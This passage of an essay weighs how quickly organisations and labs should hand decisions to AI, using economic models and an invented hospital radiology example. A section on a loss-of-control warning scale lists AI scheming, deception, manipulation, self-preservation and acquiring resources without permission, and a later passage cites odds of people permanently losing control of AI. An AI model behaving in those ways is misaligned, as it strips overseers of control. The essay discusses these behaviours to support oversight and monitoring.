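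This argument can be right. Suppose the market has already reached 60 safely, and one insurer is more careful than the rest. It would keep some human assessors in reserve, so a crossing on its step would cause a loss of 800 million instead of 1,000 million. The next unit brings 16 million whoever takes it. If the careful insurer takes it, the expected loss from a crossing is 20 million, which leaves an expected net loss of 4 million for the four insurers together. If a careless rival takes it, the expected loss is 25 million and the net loss is 9 million. The careful insurer should therefore take the step for everyone's sake only if it is more than about 44 percent sure that the rival otherwise would.

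This holds only if the careful insurer's step replaces the rival's. If the rival takes its own step anyway, the careful insurer has only added to the risk. Replacement is plausible when a hospital wants one AI system to handle its records and will buy it from somebody. It is less plausible in research, where a lab that moves ahead may show its rivals what is possible and make them hurry. Amodei concluded in September that AI companies must slow down, so he does not think the argument from rivals justifies going as fast as possible.

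Every company can also argue at the same time that the others would take the step anyway, and each may be right only because the others think the same. A company can find out without stopping alone by offering to stop if its rivals do. It loses little if they refuse, but if they agree, it needs some way to check that they have kept their word.

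## Setting the pace and keeping the means to reverse

An organisation still has to decide how fast to go even if its rivals have agreed to stop when it does. Going slowly helps only if the organisation learns something in the extra time that could change its next decision. What it can learn depends on where the information comes from.

| Where the information comes from | Example from a hospital | What follows for pace |
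|---|---|---|
| Going further | Whether the hospital could cope after dismissing its last human scan readers | Waiting beforehand teaches nothing, and small steps alone don't lower the total risk |
| Time | Whether the AI's supplier stays in business | Waiting helps, even if the hospital isn't using the AI |
| Use | How often the AI misreads children's scans | The hospital has to use the AI, but can start small |
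| Tests that can't cause a crossing | Whether staff could read every scan for a weekend without AI | The hospital can move as fast as it can test |

A test can be far more informative than waiting. The insurer that jumped to 50 has a legacy of 37.5 percent and a mean delay of 20 years, so a year without visible harm lowers the legacy only to about 36 percent. The insurer could instead have its staff settle all claims by hand for two weeks. If it would pass this test 95 percent of the time when it had not crossed the threshold, and 10 percent of the time when it had, a pass would lower the legacy to about 6 percent.

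### Why two models disagree about pace

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. A sector should switch once

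this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck).

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so sectors switch one after another, starting with those that a disaster would harm least.

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster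 growth speeds up adoption.

These long waits depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it were 50 percent better from the start, the same formula would give full adoption after about 29 years in the slower-growth case, instead of 43. AI that already does a job better or more cheaply than people is closer to a technology that starts out better.

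Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit but, if it is harmful, also does a larger damage d. The chance that the planner discovers the harm after the first period equals the share of AI she adopted, so she learns nothing if she adopts none.

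If she can undo adoption, she should adopt fully at first as long as the chance of harm is below

(1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is the weight she gives to the second period. (The January 2024 version of the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, this limit is 49 percent. Without learning it would be 33 percent. The table uses the same numbers to work out how much AI she should adopt in the first period. In the last column, she has a 50 percent chance of discovering any harm just by waiting.

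| Can she undo adoption? | Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use | Learning with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | All | All | All |
| Yes | 35% | None | All | None |
| No | 30% | All | 59% | None |
| No | 35% | None | 46% | None |

When a decision-maker can learn about AI only by using it and can't undo that use, an optimist slows down and a pessimist speeds up, so that both try AI at about half scale. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait corresponds to the last column.

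The right model depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in use as in the laboratory, but he argues that such tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain summary of his argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may teach people how to use a technology safely, but leave this to later work.

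Both models assume that AI is either harmful or harmless from the start, so using it can reveal the harm but can't cause it. With an unknown threshold, wider use causes the harm by crossing the threshold, and a trial covering half the economy could be enough to cross it. Gans's case for moving quickly therefore applies to mistakes people can undo. It is much weaker for a step such as dismissing the last experts, unless one organisation takes that step alone and the others can learn from the result.

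### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning over time in a model of a company expanding a technology that it can't later scale back. The company gains more than society if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may go in each period, adjusting the cap as information arrives, and letting the company decide how far to go below the cap.

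This works because the company is keener to go ahead than society is, so anything that makes the company hold back would also give society reason to. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or is waiting to learn more. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. They assume that the cap is enforced, but the agreed limits proposed for AI companies still lack enforcement.

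### Take reversible steps first

An organisation should start by handing AI the decisions it can take back, because it can learn from using AI on these with the least risk. Governments can do something similar with what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm adopt AI freely and the others wait until a set date. Without such rules, companies may adopt AI in the wrong order, because they consider the damage to themselves and not to others. A social media company, for example, may profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy.

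The rule delays some of the most valuable uses, since these may also be hard to reverse. It can also fail even when everyone follows it, as the software company could undo any single step within two weeks but not all of them together. An organisation should therefore estimate how long it would take to reverse everything it has delegated. If that time grows with every step, the steps are no longer really reversible.

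### Fix the stopping level and the evidence in advance

By the time an organisation reaches its stopping level, it has usually spent the savings and lost some of the staff who would have argued for stopping. A large legacy can also make restraint look pointless. The organisation should therefore write down, before the first step, how far it will go and what evidence would justify going further. That evidence must be something that would look different if the organisation had gone too far. Customer satisfaction is not suitable evidence if it would stay high for years after the organisation crossed the threshold.

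People who agree about the danger may still accept different levels of risk because some are more averse to risk than others. In one case with fairly high risk aversion, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner should accept at most about a 0.0028 percent immediate risk of extinction from AI. With low risk aversion, the planner would accept far more.

A limit set without knowing where the tipping threshold is may block steps that later prove safe, so the rule should also specify what evidence would justify raising the limit. The rule is failing if managers relax it whenever it would stop them, especially if the department that wants the next step also judges the evidence.

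### Wait for as long as the harm would take to show

If an organisation takes its next step before harm from the last one could have appeared, it has learned nothing from the pause. Suppose a step had a chance F of causing a crossing, and harm is equally likely to appear in any month afterwards, with a mean delay of m. To bring the chance of a hidden crossing down to p, the organisation has to wait

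t = m × ln[F(1 − p) / (p(1 − F))].

If no harm appears, lowering the estimated probability of hidden harm from 5 percent to 1 percent takes about 1.65 times the mean delay before such harm would appear. That is about ten months if the mean delay is six months, but 33 years if it is twenty years. Waiting is therefore practical only for harm that appears quickly. For slower harm, the organisation needs a test that reveals the problem sooner.

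The organisation gives up benefits while it waits between steps, and its staff may keep losing skill. If harm from one step keeps appearing after the next has begun, the waits are too short. Equal waits after every step are also suspicious, because they probably follow the budget calendar.

### Keep people in practice and rehearse taking decisions back

A written right to take decisions back is of little use if nobody can still do the work. How much practice people need is uncertain, though in Park and colleagues' simulation, doing a fifth of tasks without AI nearly doubled the skill people kept. How often to test them depends on the job. Detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors fell within three months, whereas Park and colleagues infer a loss of skill among airline pilots and spread it over about twenty years of autopilot use. A yearly test could miss a decline as fast as the doctors'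 until it was well advanced.

Employers will probably provide too little practice if they consider only their own interests. A hospital that trains a doctor pays the whole cost, but other hospitals also benefit if she moves or teaches. According to MIT's summary of a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people's efforts to learn also add to shared knowledge. Very accurate AI weakens their reason to make that effort, and shared knowledge can pass a tipping point.

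Spending on recovery can also reduce the need to wait. Gans finds that the better a planner can limit harm, the less she needs to learn before adopting AI. He also recommends supporting several kinds of AI, because by the time harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that switching is difficult. An organisation could apply this by keeping a second supplier.

Rehearsing a return to human work takes staff time, and people may do the work worse than the AI would. Rehearsals can also give false confidence if managers announce them weeks ahead or rely on the same few veterans each time. The clearest sign that rehearsals are failing is that each return to human work takes longer than the last.

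### Measure the trend

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking over time which groups of people and AIs have the power to decide, since each change may look harmless on its own. For high-stakes areas such as the military and critical infrastructure, they suggest minimum levels of human participation. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires expertise and institutional knowledge as well as legal authority.

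Tests of new AI models usually cover the models' capabilities and safety. According to RAND's interview with Boudreaux, he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would examine how each new model might affect human decision-making where people use it. A bank could learn from such an audit, for example, that a model that passes every safety test would leave its loan officers with nothing to decide.

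Measuring takes time, and it can mislead if people start working to improve the numbers. If the measures stay steady while rehearsals get worse, the organisation is measuring the wrong things.

### Whether warning signs come in time

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has observed any of these behaviours, at level 1 they appear only in research, at level 3 they form a pattern across several real deployments, and at level 5 control has failed and harm is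 widespread. The scale also marks the point beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

Nobody has shown that these indicators would give notice in time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give three reasons they might not: AI could escape control in unforeseen ways, a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and AI can act faster than people can respond. They also take no position on which level the world has reached.

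All seven indicators concern how AI behaves. A hospital could dismiss every doctor who can read scans while its AI worked honestly and stayed at level 0. Moon and Boudreaux's measures are more relevant to that kind of loss, but they offer no evidence about advance notice either.

Whether a warning comes in time also depends on how long the response takes. Six months' warning is useful to a hospital that can return to human work in a month, but nearly useless to one that would first have to spend years training new doctors. Keeping people in practice therefore makes every warning sign more valuable.

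### A hospital puts the rules to work

Suppose a hospital with 20 radiologists wants AI to take over reading chest X-rays, then mammograms, then body scans and finally emergency head scans. The AI would pass difficult cases to a radiologist with a suggested reading. Each handover would save the hospital $2 million a year. The figures are invented.

The hospital starts with chest X-rays, because every radiologist can read them and could resume doing so within a week. The supplier offers a discount of half a million a year if the hospital converts its archive to a format that only the AI can use. The hospital refuses because it could not reverse the conversion.

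Before the AI reads its first X-ray, the board decides that the AI may take over at most three of the four services. The AI may take over another service only if the radiologists can read a weekend's scans for all the services already handed over, without AI, by Monday evening, and miss no more than they did before the AI arrived. Only the board can change these conditions.

The board worries most that radiologists will leave and trainees will stop applying once the routine work has gone. It expects this to show after six months on average, which calls for a wait of about ten months, but it waits twelve to see a full year's applications. Trainees also learn the basics on X-rays, and gaps in their skill might not show until they become senior five years later. The hospital can't wait that long, so it keeps a quarter of the X-rays for people to read, at a cost of half a million a year, and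 tests its trainees annually.

Every three months it holds a weekend without AI, with extra doctors on call so that urgent patients don't wait. In the first year, the staff always finish by Monday noon, and the board hands mammograms over to the AI. In the second year, they finish on Monday evening, then on Tuesday, then on Wednesday. The share of AI suggestions that radiologists reject also falls, from 8 to 2 percent. When other doctors reread a random sample, they find that the AI makes as many mistakes as before and the radiologists are catching fewer of them.

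The hospital fails its own test, even though no patient has been harmed and the AI runs only two of its three permitted services. The board therefore postpones body scans and returns half the mammograms to people. If the rehearsals then improve, the hospital can try again with more practice. If they keep getting worse, the cause may be something a freeze can't stop, such as retirements, and the hospital needs to recruit.

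The finance director then proposes closing the training programme, which would save 1.5 million a year, or 30 million in present value at a discount rate of 5 percent. The board estimates a 10 percent chance that the hospital could never rebuild the programme, which would mean a loss of 400 million. The expected loss of 40 million exceeds the 30 million saving, so the programme stays open. If a neighbouring hospital agreed to train its doctors, the chance might fall to 5 percent and the expected loss to 20 million. Closing the programme would then make sense, unless the neighbour was planning to close its own programme for the same reason.

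### When waiting costs more than it saves

Suppose a smaller hospital has no radiologist at night, and stroke patients wait hours for someone to read their head scans. AI would read them in minutes and prevent ten deaths a year. The board estimates a 1 percent chance that using AI this way would make the hospital permanently dependent on it, which would eventually cause 200 deaths.

Ten patients would die during a year's wait, which would avoid an expected loss of only two lives even if it revealed for certain whether the step was safe. Waiting could be worthwhile only if the chance of a crossing were above 5 percent. The hospital should therefore start at once. It can still leave daytime head scans to its doctors and hold rehearsals, because neither delays the benefit at night. Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for slowing down when technology improves quickly doesn't justify waiting here, because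 better AI in ten years can't help someone who dies this year.

Waiting can also be dangerous if the present situation is already risky. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running today's AI, which adds up month by month, from the danger of building a stronger model, which depends on how far developers go. Going slower does not by itself change the danger of building, and it adds months of running. It reduces the total danger only if safety research in those months lowers the later danger by more than the extra running adds.

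Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 40 percent. The pause adds less than 2 percentage points of risk because the AI is still fairly safe at that stage. On the same numbers, a one-month pause near the end would carry a risk of more than 40 percent by itself, because the AI is by then so dangerous to run.

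A lab could do much better if it spent its first year entirely on safety research, put its spare computing power into that research, and then developed AI at the original pace. The risk would be 8 percent even if the research were about 30 percent less productive than Gan assumes, but customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the lab instead gave all its computing power to customers during a pause, it would learn about safety at only half its usual rate.
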